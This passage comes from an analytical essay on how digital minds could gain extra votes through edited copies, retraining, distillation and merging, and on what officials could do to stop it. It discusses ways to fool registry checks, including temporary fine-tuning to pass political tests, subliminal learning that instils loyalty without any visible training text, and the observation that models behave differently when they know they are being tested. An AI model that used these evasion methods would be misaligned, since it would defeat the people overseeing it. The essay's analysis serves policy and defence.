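This weakens the favourite-colour trick, but perhaps less than it seems, because a careful cheat would choose traits with no political associations. Graham and his co-authors chose the two tastes because they expected them to track American political divisions. When they trained models to prefer classical music or to enjoy all kinds, the shifts were less orderly, and the classical version ended up further left on the environment.

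Changing a model's favourite sports team is closer to a trivial edit. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two versions of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on answers to questions about its favourite team. One version learned 99 answers naming teams from the American South, and the other 98 naming teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal.

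Instead, the two versions resembled each other and differed from the original. Both became more favourable to the right to bear arms and to abortion. On a scale from 0 to 9, the original almost always gave gay marriage a 9, while both new versions occasionally gave it a 1. When asked to explain the 1, the southern version sometimes defended it and sometimes answered that the score should have been a 9.

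Terry suggests that the models may just have learned to express opinions, since the original usually denied having any. If so, training a model to name a favourite colour might have the same effect. Terry also suspects that some of the spread is incoherence. Neither explanation helps a cheat much, because a cheat can't rely on a voter that answers at random.

The evidence conflicts on whether the content of the training matters. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning changed models' scores on a popular questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale, but whether the training data were political made no distinct difference. Graham and colleagues found shifts in consistent directions, mostly by having a model judge open-ended answers. On a set of public opinion questions with no judge, the partisan score moved only from 0.05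 to 0.01 after training on right-leaning economics and to 0.07 after left-leaning economics. A ballot is more like a questionnaire than a conversation, so a copy's votes may be steadier than its most alarming answers suggest.

For someone trying to cheat, changing the persona through instructions seems safer than fine-tuning. Graham's team told the original model to act as, for example, an economist who emphasises market efficiency. Its tone changed strongly, but its underlying ideology shifted less coherently. When they put five of the training examples into the instructions, this produced most of the effect of fine-tuning on economics, but the right-leaning examples had little effect on other subjects. Writing politics into the persona seems less safe. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave models personas with particular ideologies and found that richer descriptions typically moved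 the larger models further from their original positions.

Standing instructions have a disadvantage as a disguise, because officials can delete them, examine the model, and find the same weights as before.

A maker who prefers fine-tuning can reduce the side effects. When Graham and his colleagues mixed their economics examples with an equal number of ordinary helpful answers, the right-leaning model still differed significantly from the original in only 2 of 10 subject areas. The left-leaning model still differed in all 10, but by about half as much. The 2025 paper on political topics distinguishes "general" political neurons, which affect many topics, from those tied to a single topic. A maker who could find the general ones might keep them unchanged while training the rest of the network.

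Most importantly, the maker can test each edited copy on a hundred past ballot questions and discard any that vote the wrong way. If only one copy in four kept its politics, the maker would need about 400 attempts to get 99 reliable founders, each attempt using perhaps a hundred training examples, and officials would see only those 99. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes earlier work that used persona vectors to detect changes in behaviour caused by fine-tuning, so these could help the maker check copies too. Officials could use the same tool to look for evidence that a copy had changed, but these copies have changed, even though they still vote the same way.

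All these experiments used language models, whose politics may be shallower than those of a digital mind with a real claim to vote. People generally keep their convictions when their musical taste changes, and a digital mind with firm convictions might too, which would make the disguise easier.

### Small edits that make a different voter

If 100 questions about music can change a mind's politics, as in the same experiments, then a small edit can make a different voter. An honest copy would therefore have a good objection if officials treated every lightly edited copy as part of its old lineage.

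Graham and his co-authors trained GPT-4.1 on just 50 examples of workplace advice, written like a consultant's guidance on hiring, performance reviews and conflicts. The model moved left by 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 90 per cent as far as the model they trained on left-leaning economics. If a copy of a digital mind changed in this way while working in a personnel department, it would disagree with its original at the next election, without either having planned it. One vote per lineage would make the two share a ballot.

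In the example with 100 traits, an honest copy might change its mind about all 3 political traits and nothing else. It would then vote the other way on everything but fail the test, because it differs from its original in only 3 traits. A sham copy that reverses the other 97 passes easily and votes exactly as its maker wants. The size of an edit is therefore a poor guide to whether there is a new voter. For emulations, the proportion of stored data changed would be no better, since any two human brains presumably have much in common.

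Officials could test political views directly and give a separate vote only to a copy that disagrees with its original. A commenter in the 2013 thread objected that if the government decides how offspring must differ from their parents so that they vote differently, that isn't very different from the government "just dispensing with voting and setting the policy itself". The rule would also be odd if applied to humans, since two people who agree about everything still get a vote each.

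Such a test would also be unreliable, because the applicant knows what the officials want to hear. Another commenter in the thread pointed out that a mind could learn to imitate a typical member of the public in any interview while running a program hostile to that public's values. Even models with no such plan give different answers when they know they are being tested. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, most runs moved slightly towards the political centre when the researchers reminded the model that it was taking a political test. The paper attributes this to how the task was framed rather than to the models becoming more neutral.

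A maker could also pass the test by changing a copy temporarily. It could fine-tune the copy until the copy sincerely holds different views, register it, and fine-tune it back once it has the vote. To catch this, officials would have to keep examining voters' opinions after registration and withdraw votes from those whose views had come to match their relatives'.

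## Near-duplicates retrained from scratch

Officials who know how to compare weights have a good chance of recognising an edited copy, because it keeps most of its original's weights. A mind retrained from scratch inherits none of them. Its maker starts with a new seed, the number that determines the random weights a model has before training.

Each false founder needs its own training run. If the maker trained one new mind and copied it 98 times, all 99 would share weights, and officials could group them into a single lineage. Each extra vote therefore costs as much as training a new mind, far more than making an edited copy, which costs almost nothing.

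### Repeating the training or copying the answers

A maker who still has the original's training data can repeat the training with a new random seed. The maker can also use distillation, having the original answer many questions and training the new mind on its answers. Only distillation would work for an emulation, because it never had a training run, and the new mind would train on records of what the emulation said and did.

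Public figures for the cost of a full training run are scarce and quickly go out of date. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model, released at the end of 2024, at $5.6 million. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI call that figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data they allege DeepSeek took from American models. The omission matters less for someone repeating their own training run, since they already have the data. At $5.6 million each, the 99 false founders that a lineage needs to outvote 99 others would cost about $554 million.

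Distilling a model takes a fraction of the time and cost of developing the same abilities independently, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic makes the Claude models and was complaining about rivals who had distilled them. In one experiment in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), the student model was trained on 40,000 passages of 512 word-pieces each, or about 20 million word-pieces. The small Pythia language models discussed in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) were each trained on 300 billion, roughly 15,000 times as many.

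That comparison overstates the saving from distillation, because the student in the experiment was Llama-3-8B, a model that Meta had already trained. Developers usually distil into a model that can already read and write, and the student inherits that model's weights rather than its teacher's. A student that began as Llama might pass as a founder if no version of Llama had ever registered to vote, but 99 such students would share weights with one another. A maker who wants 99 unrelated minds has to start each from random weights and teach it language as well as opinions, which uses up much of the saving.

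Neither method gives an exact duplicate. The students in *WoE Wrote It?* were 2 to 3 per cent less accurate than their teachers. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) describes training classifiers to tell a teacher's answers from a student's. Distillation made the classifiers less effective, but they could still detect some difference. These differences hardly matter for voting fraud, because the new mind can vote as its maker wants even if it is slightly worse at mathematics.

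### How alike separately trained models turn out

Retraining from scratch is only useful if the new model has the same opinions as the original. To find out how much the random seed matters, van der Wal and colleagues compared Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. Each seed changed the starting weights and the order of the training data, while the data itself and the settings stayed the same. They lacked the computing power to try larger models.

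Average scores on multiple-choice tests barely depended on the seed, and only two of the fifty runs stood out. Individual answers varied much more. The researchers measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On a test with four equally popular options, that means two models give the same answer about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

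On yes-or-no ballot questions with evenly balanced answers, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that a retrained mind votes the same way as its maker three times in four. On average, each such mind would add three-quarters of a vote to its maker's side and a quarter to the other side. Against 99 united opponents, the maker would then need about 197 false founders instead of 99 to expect a majority, and they would cost more than $1.1 billion.

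Larger models may agree with each other more than the Pythia models in this study, which are tiny by current standards and did no better than guessing on the harder tests. The study also didn't include political questions. A model's opinions depend heavily on the fine-tuning that follows its main training, and a maker can repeat that fine-tuning too.

Models from different companies already agree more than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They focused on errors because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right. They took answers from two public leaderboards, HELM (71 models and 14,042 questions) and Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions).

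| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

The last column is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and human pupils choose the same ones. The pattern across models is harder to explain this way. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed on errors only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, while raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation increased agreement by about 5 points. If that trend continues, better minds will be harder to tell apart by their errors, whoever made them.

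One pair of models shows how hard it can be to infer ancestry from shared mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 3,100 HELM questions, or 22 per cent, and gave different wrong answers on only about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. Two of Meta's Llama models that do have a known link agreed less often, on 97 per cent of their shared errors. The Google and Writer models may have an undisclosed connection, or the data may be faulty, but it's impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

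Multiple-choice tests leave little room for personality, so in *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored the similarity between lists, where 1 means identical meaning. For the 25 models in the main study, answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Sometimes the wording matched too, as when DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o were asked to describe a range of iPhone cases and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

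Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that the comparison with unrelated requests is too easy a test, because two descriptions of iPhone cases will resemble each other whoever writes them. They compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the bottom of the range that Jiang's team had found between models. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs passed 0.8, the main threshold for convergence.

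Some of the effect remains, since pairs in the original data passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, and 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers compared it to a river. They point out that time was among the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried, and that neither study asked any humans, who might also often compare time to a river.

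### Honest newcomers look alike too

Competing companies made these models without any plot to win votes, yet the models share mistakes and metaphors. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may have shared data sources or trained on text that other models wrote, but they could not check either explanation because the companies keep their training details private.

A registry that rejected applicants for resembling existing voters would therefore reject honest ones. Suppose 1,000 minds apply, of which 50 are retrained duplicates made to gather votes. A test that catches all 50 but also flags a tenth of the 950 honest applicants would reject 145 minds, 95 of them honest. The rule would also disadvantage whoever registered later. If two rival companies produced similar minds in the same year, only the first to file would get a voter.

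A retrained duplicate and an honest lookalike may differ only in how they came to exist and what their makers intended. Even their histories can look the same, because a company that trains each new generation of its models from random weights, on an improved version of the same data, does for commercial reasons what a cheat would do to gain votes.

It's also less obvious that the cheat has done anything wrong. The argument for making copies share a vote began with people who could produce exact duplicates of themselves. A mind trained separately from random weights is closer to a child with a strict upbringing, and five children raised in the same faith still get five votes. But parents can't produce 99 adults before the next election, and their children are free to disagree with them. The case for restricting retrained minds therefore has to rest on how quickly they can be made and how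 much control their maker has over their views, rather than on copying.

### Signs that a mind had a teacher

Distillation, unlike repeated training, involves a teacher model, and researchers have become fairly good at detecting whether a model had one. Most of them want to help AI companies find out whether a competitor has trained on their models' answers.

Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, built a test for whether a suspect model was distilled from a given teacher model. They fine-tuned 50 models on the teacher's step-by-step reasoning and 50 more, without using the teacher, on reference answers to the same questions. Then they measured how well each of these models and the suspect predicted the teacher's reasoning on 500 questions. For each question, they calculated how much better the suspect's score fitted the scores of the models trained on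 the teacher's reasoning than those of the other 50, and added up the results.

With a single question, the test can tell a distilled model from an independent one only about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Total scores over 500 questions separated the two groups perfectly. Rewording the teacher's reasoning before training on it brought the distilled models' scores closer to those of the independent group, but the test still flagged every distilled model.

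A voting registry would find this test hard to use. With 50 independent models for comparison, the test cannot guarantee a false-positive rate below about 2 per cent. An honest newcomer has to pass a comparison with every registered mind. If there are 100 of them, and each comparison has an independent 2 per cent chance of a false match, the newcomer has an 87 per cent chance of matching at least one. Cutting that to 5 per cent would take about 2,000 independent comparison models for each registered mind, or 200,000 in total. The true error rate may be much lower, since the two groups in the experiment never overlapped, but officials could not prove that to a newcomer who appealed.

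A more basic obstacle is that Chen and Du assume the teacher's owner keeps a log of the questions the suspect's maker asked and gives it to the auditor. This makes sense when the owner is a company whose model a rival has distilled. In a voting fraud, the same person owns both the teacher and the student and will not hand over the log.

Hidden marks have a similar problem. A watermark is a slight statistical preference for certain words, which readers don't notice but anyone with the right key can measure. When a teacher has one, its students tend to pick it up. In *WoE Wrote It?*, the detector flagged about 80 per cent of the texts by students of watermarked teachers and about 1 per cent of those by students of unmarked ones. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a fingerprint in a teacher's answers to school mathematics problems. When only 50 of a student's 1,000 training examples were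 mathematics problems, the fingerprint appeared in 57 of 100 test answers, well above the 22 needed for a match.

The fingerprint appeared in none of the students when the training data contained no mathematics problems, so a cheat who knew which subject carried it could leave that subject out. Further training on unmarked text can also weaken a watermark, according to *Watermark Basins* (2026), though anyone who can examine the weights can still find traces of it. Officials would have to mark every mind when it registered, before anyone had a reason to suspect it. Even then, a maker who had kept an unmarked copy could use that as the teacher.

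One method needs no mark or logs. It works with mixture-of-experts models, which send each word-piece to a few of many specialised sub-networks. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) trained one stand-in model of this kind on the teacher's text and another on the suspect's, then compared which sub-networks they used. The method classified every case correctly, even when both the teacher and the suspect were closed to inspection. It too takes a lot of computing power, because officials must train a stand-in for each mind they compare.

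None of these tests would detect a maker who repeated the full training on the original data, because the new mind would never have seen the old one's answers. A positive result also proves only that one mind learned from another's answers, which leaves open whether that makes the other mind its parent.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also pass on a preference through seemingly unrelated data, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "cats".

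Cloud's team found little sign of this when the teacher and student started from different weights. Their mathematical explanation is that if two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other on any task tends to move all its weights toward the other's, including those that affect its animal preferences.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested what a teacher model and a student model need to share for the teacher's preference for an animal to pass to the student. They used versions of Pythia with 160 million weights and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. They counted the preference as passed on if the student was more likely to name the animal than every control was.

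| Shared by teacher and student | Runs in which the preference passed | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared starting weights are evidently not essential, but they make a large difference. Work with bigger models suggests the same. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on numbers generated by a Qwen teacher named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, while a Llama student trained on the same numbers did so in a few per cent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar pattern for skills. A student became better at counting letters after training on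 unrelated answers from a teacher built on the same model, but a student built on a different model scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for its control.

Officials could use this effect to test for kinship. They would give a registered mind a harmless preference, train a copy of the applicant on numbers the registered mind generates, and check whether the copy picks up the preference. A lightly edited copy of the registered mind would probably respond strongly. A mind retrained from new random weights would probably respond weakly or not at all, so the test would clear the near-duplicates that this tactic produces.

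It might not even be reliable for edited copies. Nief and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when the standing instructions changed between training and testing, and vanished when they trained all the student's weights instead of a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did produce the effect when training all the weights, but in a much smaller model. They also found that some research models released alongside *PolyPythias* had the same starting weights, though they were labelled as having different ones, and had to train replacements. A registry that relies on makers' own records can therefore be wrong even when the makers are careful and have no reason to lie.

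For a cheat, subliminal learning is more useful as a way to instil loyalty. A maker who owns the teacher can train the student on the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next word-piece, which carry much more information than finished text. When Tang's team did this, a preference for an animal passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and in their main comparison a shared starting point gave no consistent advantage. The training text never mentioned the animal, so an official who read all of a cheat's training text looking for political instruction might find none.

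More transferred through the probabilities themselves. When the researchers removed animal names from them, transfer dropped sharply, and almost nothing passed from the smaller Pythia model to a larger one. These results all concern preferences for animals, trees and colours. It is unknown whether loyalty to a party would transfer as easily and survive a mind's later experience.

### The 2026 dispute over distillation

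AI companies have strong commercial reasons to prove that a rival distilled their models, and their difficulty doing so suggests that a voting registry would struggle too. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

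That September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (the same four plus StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, though they accepted that the technique itself is legitimate. They advised American companies to watch for suspicious accounts and traffic, share what they found, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers.

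These defences all work only when the student's maker has to query someone else's model. A lineage that distils one of its own members needs no fraudulent accounts and produces no suspicious traffic.

The details of distillation are hard to establish, even for three agencies. The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Anthropic did not release it until the end of September 2025. The agencies may have meant a longer period, but a mind that stood to lose its vote would use the discrepancy to challenge the evidence.

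Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in July, at a meeting with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne. They said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The reporters, who reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, note that distillation is not illegal and is also common outside China.

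The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides accept that distillation took place, so proving it would not settle how much it contributed.

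A registry would face the same question of degree. In a 2024 project that AsiaOne describes, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Nearly all of that model's knowledge came from elsewhere, but if its politics came from those 5,000 answers, it would vote the same way as o1.

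## Merging lineages to concentrate votes

In a merger, one lineage absorbs others and casts whatever votes the rule lets the merged lineage keep. Edited copies and retrained minds must pass as founders to bring their maker any votes. Merging avoids that test because the absorbed minds already have votes.

A merge can mean that two minds fuse into one, or that two lineages combine their entries in the register, so that their members share a vote but remain separate minds. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Strange Intelligence*, calls beings that divide and merge at will "fission-fusion monsters".

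### How developers merge AI models today

Two AI models can be merged by simply averaging their weights, the lists of numbers that define them. If models A and B have the same layout, each weight in the merged model is (1 − α) times A's weight plus α times B's, where α, between 0 and 1, sets the proportions. According to Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, the merged model needs no further training and takes no more compute to run than one of its parents.

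Averaging works best when both models are fine-tuned versions of the same original. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so each neuron does roughly the same thing in both models. If the two models began from different random weights, their neurons are in unrelated orders, and plain averaging typically produces a model that performs badly. Developers can try to match up the neurons first, but Song and Zheng still consider a shared starting point the most important condition for success. Developers can therefore merge a lineage's offshoots back into it more easily than they can merge in a model from another lineage.

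Merging is common and takes little compute. When *MERGE³* (2025) came out, about 30 per cent of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM leaderboard were merges. A plain average needs no search, but some developers run an automated search for the best proportions. *Model Merging* (2026) reports a method that does this in about a day on one consumer graphics card, with as little as a fiftieth of the compute previously needed.

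A merged model has several parents, and some of those may be merges too. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) examined 143 models in a single Qwen family, each made by fine-tuning, merging or both. To count each merged model only once, *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) assigned it to whichever parent had the most downloads. That is reasonable for statistics, but a voter would object to being assigned to a lineage because one of its parents was popular.

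More than 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face have no documented parents, according to a measurement cited by Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) in *modelDNA*. Their tool estimates a merged model's recipe from its weights. A merged model is close to a weighted sum of its parents, so the same sum roughly holds for any sample of weights taken from the same positions in each model. The tool calculates which proportions best fit that sample. For one merge with a published recipe, it came within 0.011 of the true proportions.

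The tool works less well when the candidate parents are closely related, and then warns that it can't reliably divide the credit between them. To tell merges from ordinary fine-tunes, it measures how much better a mixture of parents fits than the best single parent. An exact merge scores near 1 and a merge with later fine-tuning about 0.4, but a model with no second parent can score about 0.25 by chance. A maker who fine-tuned for longer after merging might bring the score down to that level.

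These merges leave the parents running, so the new model is more like a child than a union. In *New in Draft*, a blog post excerpting his paper, Schwitzgebel imagines AI couples who have children by blending their initial parameters and adding some variation. Such a child seems to have a fair claim to its own vote, but two allied lineages could produce a different child for every value of α. If a child also inherited its parents' votes while they kept theirs, merging would duplicate those votes. A rule that passes votes to a merged mind therefore has to stop the parents from voting.

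### What happens to the votes

When lineages merge, a rule could let the merged lineage keep all their votes, only one, or some number in between. Suppose 100 lineages have one vote each and divide 40 to 60 on an issue. A lineage in the minority starts absorbing others, and the merged lineage always votes as the absorber did.

| Rule at a merge | Effect on its side's margin of absorbing an ally | Effect of absorbing an opponent | Opponents it must absorb to win |
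|---|---|---|---|
| Votes add up | 0 | +2 | 11 |
| Half of each absorbed vote lapses | −0.5 | +1.5 | 14 |
| Merged lineage has one vote | −1 | +1 | 21 |

Letting a merged mind keep all its lineages' votes is fair to minds that merge for honest reasons, since they lose nothing, but it makes every small lineage worth acquiring. Allowing the merged mind only one vote discourages allies from merging, but a lineage still benefits from absorbing an opponent, whose vote disappears. Cancelling only some of the extra votes is a compromise between these two rules. If the extra votes instead lapsed after a set period, lineages would have a reason to merge just before an election.

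The one-vote rule also encourages minds to stay officially separate. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes a hypothetical process that joins brains through artificial connections. A few connections might only improve communication, while enough of them might turn two minds into one. Officials would have to decide at what point two voters had become one, and every pair that wanted to keep both votes would stop just short of that point.

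A commenter on *Ideas wanted* proposed replacing elections with merging. Each conscious being would contribute some of its memories to a composite leader, and similar memories would count only once, so duplicates would add almost nothing. A lineage could respond with manufactured divergence, deliberately giving its copies varied experiences.

### Splitting and merging in a cycle

Letting a merged mind keep the combined votes of the minds that formed it is most dangerous when officials also grant a new vote to any branch that has diverged enough from its original. A mind with one vote can copy itself, let the copy diverge until it qualifies for its own vote, and then merge with it to form one mind with two votes. Each round adds a vote, so after 99 rounds the mind has 100 votes and can outvote 99 other lineages with one vote each. If it makes ten branches per round, it needs only ten rounds.

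The lineage could get the same votes by leaving its branches separate, but it would have to keep them all running, and a branch that had really diverged might not vote as the lineage wanted. Merging also frees places on the register. In the earlier example of minds with 100 traits, requiring minds to differ in at least 50 left room for at most 32 with the same politics. A lineage that reabsorbs each branch before making the next never needs more than two places.

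If half of each absorbed vote lapses, each round of the cycle still adds half a vote. A limit of one split a year, which Schwitzgebel considers for AI persons, would slow the cycle without ending it. Giving the merged mind a single vote ends the cycle but disadvantages honest minds, as already described.

Vote conservation ends the cycle without that drawback. The copy takes half of the original's vote and keeps only that half, however far it diverges. When the two merge, their halves add up to one vote, so the lineage still has one vote even after a thousand rounds.

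Conservation disadvantages a branch that has truly become someone else, because the branch never gets a whole vote. Officials could give such a branch a fresh vote and cancel that vote if the branch merged back with its relatives. But two allied lineages could then swap branches, each merging with the other's branch. Neither merge would join close relatives, so officials wouldn't cancel the fresh votes, and each lineage would end up with two votes. To prevent this, officials would have to cancel a fresh vote whenever its holder merged with anyone.

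### Takeover from within

An outsider can also capture a lineage's vote by joining it. Suppose five lineages each cast one vote by majority decision of their members, and three of the lineages have nine members each. If an outsider merges ten copies into each of those three, the copies hold a majority of 10 to 9. The outsider then controls three of the five votes with 30 copies, however many members the other two lineages have.

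Under one vote per lineage, extra copies add no votes to their own lineage, but they can take over another lineage by joining it and outnumbering its members. This takes m + 1 copies for a lineage with m members, so the smallest lineages are the easiest to take over. In the electorate of 99 lone minds and one lineage of 1,000 instances, the large lineage could place two copies with each of fifty lone minds. With its own vote, it would then control 51 of the 100 votes using only 100 copies.

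A lineage can defend itself by requiring its members' consent to a merger, but if a majority is enough, an outsider can still take over in stages. Suppose four of the nine members already favour the outsider. Once the lineage has admitted two of the outsider's copies, the outsider's side has 6 of 11 members and can admit the rest by itself. Requiring unanimous consent prevents this, but lets any member block a merger that all the others want. It gives no extra protection to a lineage of one mind, whose own consent is enough under either rule.

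Consent also means little if the outsider designed the minds that give it. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent doesn't reliably protect even AIs as capable as a human adult, particularly when someone has engineered that consent. They are concerned with minds made to accept exploitation, but someone who can make such minds can presumably also make a lineage that agrees to take in ten new relatives.

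There is some reason to expect lineages to guard against outside control. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose "algorithmic corporations", which humans would own and AIs would run. They argue that the AIs in charge would share control only with AIs that had the same goals, since a mistake could lose the company its assets, and that careless companies would eventually run out of money. This argument seems weaker for votes. A lineage that loses control of one vote in 100 may hardly notice, and an outsider needs to win only one election, which could happen long before careless lineages suffer for their mistakes.

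Freezing votes at the moment of merging is a stronger defence. Each mind, including any newcomer, keeps the share of a vote it had before. If the outsider's 1,000 instances share one vote, ten of them bring a hundredth of a vote. The nine original members still have one vote between them, so the newcomers control about 1 per cent of the combined 1.01 votes. The defence works only while the members remain separate minds. If they fuse into one mind with a single opinion, freezing can limit how many votes that mind holds but not whose views it expresses.

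### Buying votes by merger

Small lineages may also be willing to sell their votes. A lone mind that can't pay for its computing time might merge with a rich lineage that can, and bring its vote along.

Most democracies ban vote selling, and the secret ballot helps enforce the ban because a buyer can't check how the seller voted. A buyer who merges with the seller doesn't need to check, because there is no longer a separate voter who could break the bargain. One payment also covers every future election.

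Political parties also persuade others to join forces, so a ban on all politically motivated mergers would be hard to justify. But party members keep their own votes. They can vote against the party or leave it, and a party that neglects them may lose the next election. A fused mind has no members who can leave. Lineages that only combine their entries in the register could have a right to withdraw with the votes they brought, which would make them more like a party. This right would also lower the price of a vote, since a seller could withdraw after being paid.

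Officials might instead require minds to fuse in equal proportions. With α at 0.01, a buyer hardly changes when it absorbs another mind's vote. If it had to fuse equally with ten minds in turn, its original weights would make up only 1/1,024 of the final mixture. This would deter a buyer who wanted its own views to survive, but it would be much less of a deterrent to minds that already agreed.

### Blocs with less measured power

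Holding more votes doesn't always give a lineage a larger share of voting power. *Annexations and Alliances* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2000) distinguishes annexation, in which one voter takes over others' votes and only that voter needs to benefit, from a bloc that voters form by agreement, which has to benefit all its members.

Absolute Banzhaf power measures a voter's influence as the chance that the voter decides the outcome when everyone else votes yes or no at random. Annexing another voter never lowers the annexer's absolute power, but it can lower the annexer's Banzhaf index, which is its share of all voters' total power. Felsenthal and Machover call this drop in the index the bloc paradox.

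Aziz and colleagues found an example with seven voters. One has 6 votes, another has 5, and five small voters have 1 each. A proposal needs 11 of the 16 votes to pass. The largest voter then annexes one of the small ones.

| Voter | Chance of deciding, before | After | Share of power, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest (6 votes, then 7) | 0.516 | 0.531 | 47.8% | 47.2% |
| Second (5 votes) | 0.484 | 0.469 | 44.9% | 41.7% |
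| All remaining small voters | 0.078 | 0.125 | 7.2% | 11.1% |

The annexer decides more often than before, but its share falls because the remaining small voters gain even more. A small voter decides only when the largest voter is in favour, the second is against, and every other small voter is in favour. With one fewer independent small voter, that combination is twice as likely.

Annexing a voter with more votes can also add less power than annexing one with fewer. In another of their examples, six voters have 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 9. If the first voter annexes the other voter with 3 votes, its index is 0.400. If it annexes the voter with 2, its index is 0.412.

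Members of a voluntary bloc also have to decide how the bloc will vote. Felsenthal and Machover consider six voters with one vote each, where a proposal needs four votes to pass. Each voter has a power of 0.31. If three of them form a bloc, it has a power of 0.875, slightly less than their combined 0.94 before. But if they decide the bloc's vote by majority, each member has half of the bloc's power, or 0.44, so all three gain. If they require unanimity within the bloc, each has only 0.22, less than the 0.31 they had alone.

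A bloc of two never benefits both partners. Its absolute power equals the sum of theirs, and they can either split it equally or let one of them decide everything. If they split it equally, equal partners keep the power they had, while the stronger of two unequal partners loses some. So a lineage that merges with one other can gain influence only at its partner's expense, which suggests it would have to offer something else in return.

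People have misjudged real councils by confusing influence with share of power. Other scholars calculated that if Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece voted as a bloc in the European Union's Council of Ministers, their combined share of power, as measured by the Banzhaf index, would fall from 0.322 to 0.247. Critics asked why the four would form such a bloc. Felsenthal and Machover replied that under the voting weights of the time, the bloc's absolute power would be 0.356, compared with a total of 0.325 for the four countries voting separately. If the bloc decided its position by majority vote, all four would gain power.

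The paradoxes offer little protection against a lineage that buys votes. As with splitting, a change in the index matters only if something other than the vote depends on the index. In a simple majority vote among 100 lineages, a lineage that has absorbed enough others to hold 51 votes decides every question, and the rest have no power.

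## Defining a lineage by traceable descent

Under a descent definition, officials assign a mind to a lineage by its history. A mind made by copying or adapting an existing mind belongs to that mind's lineage, however much it has changed since.

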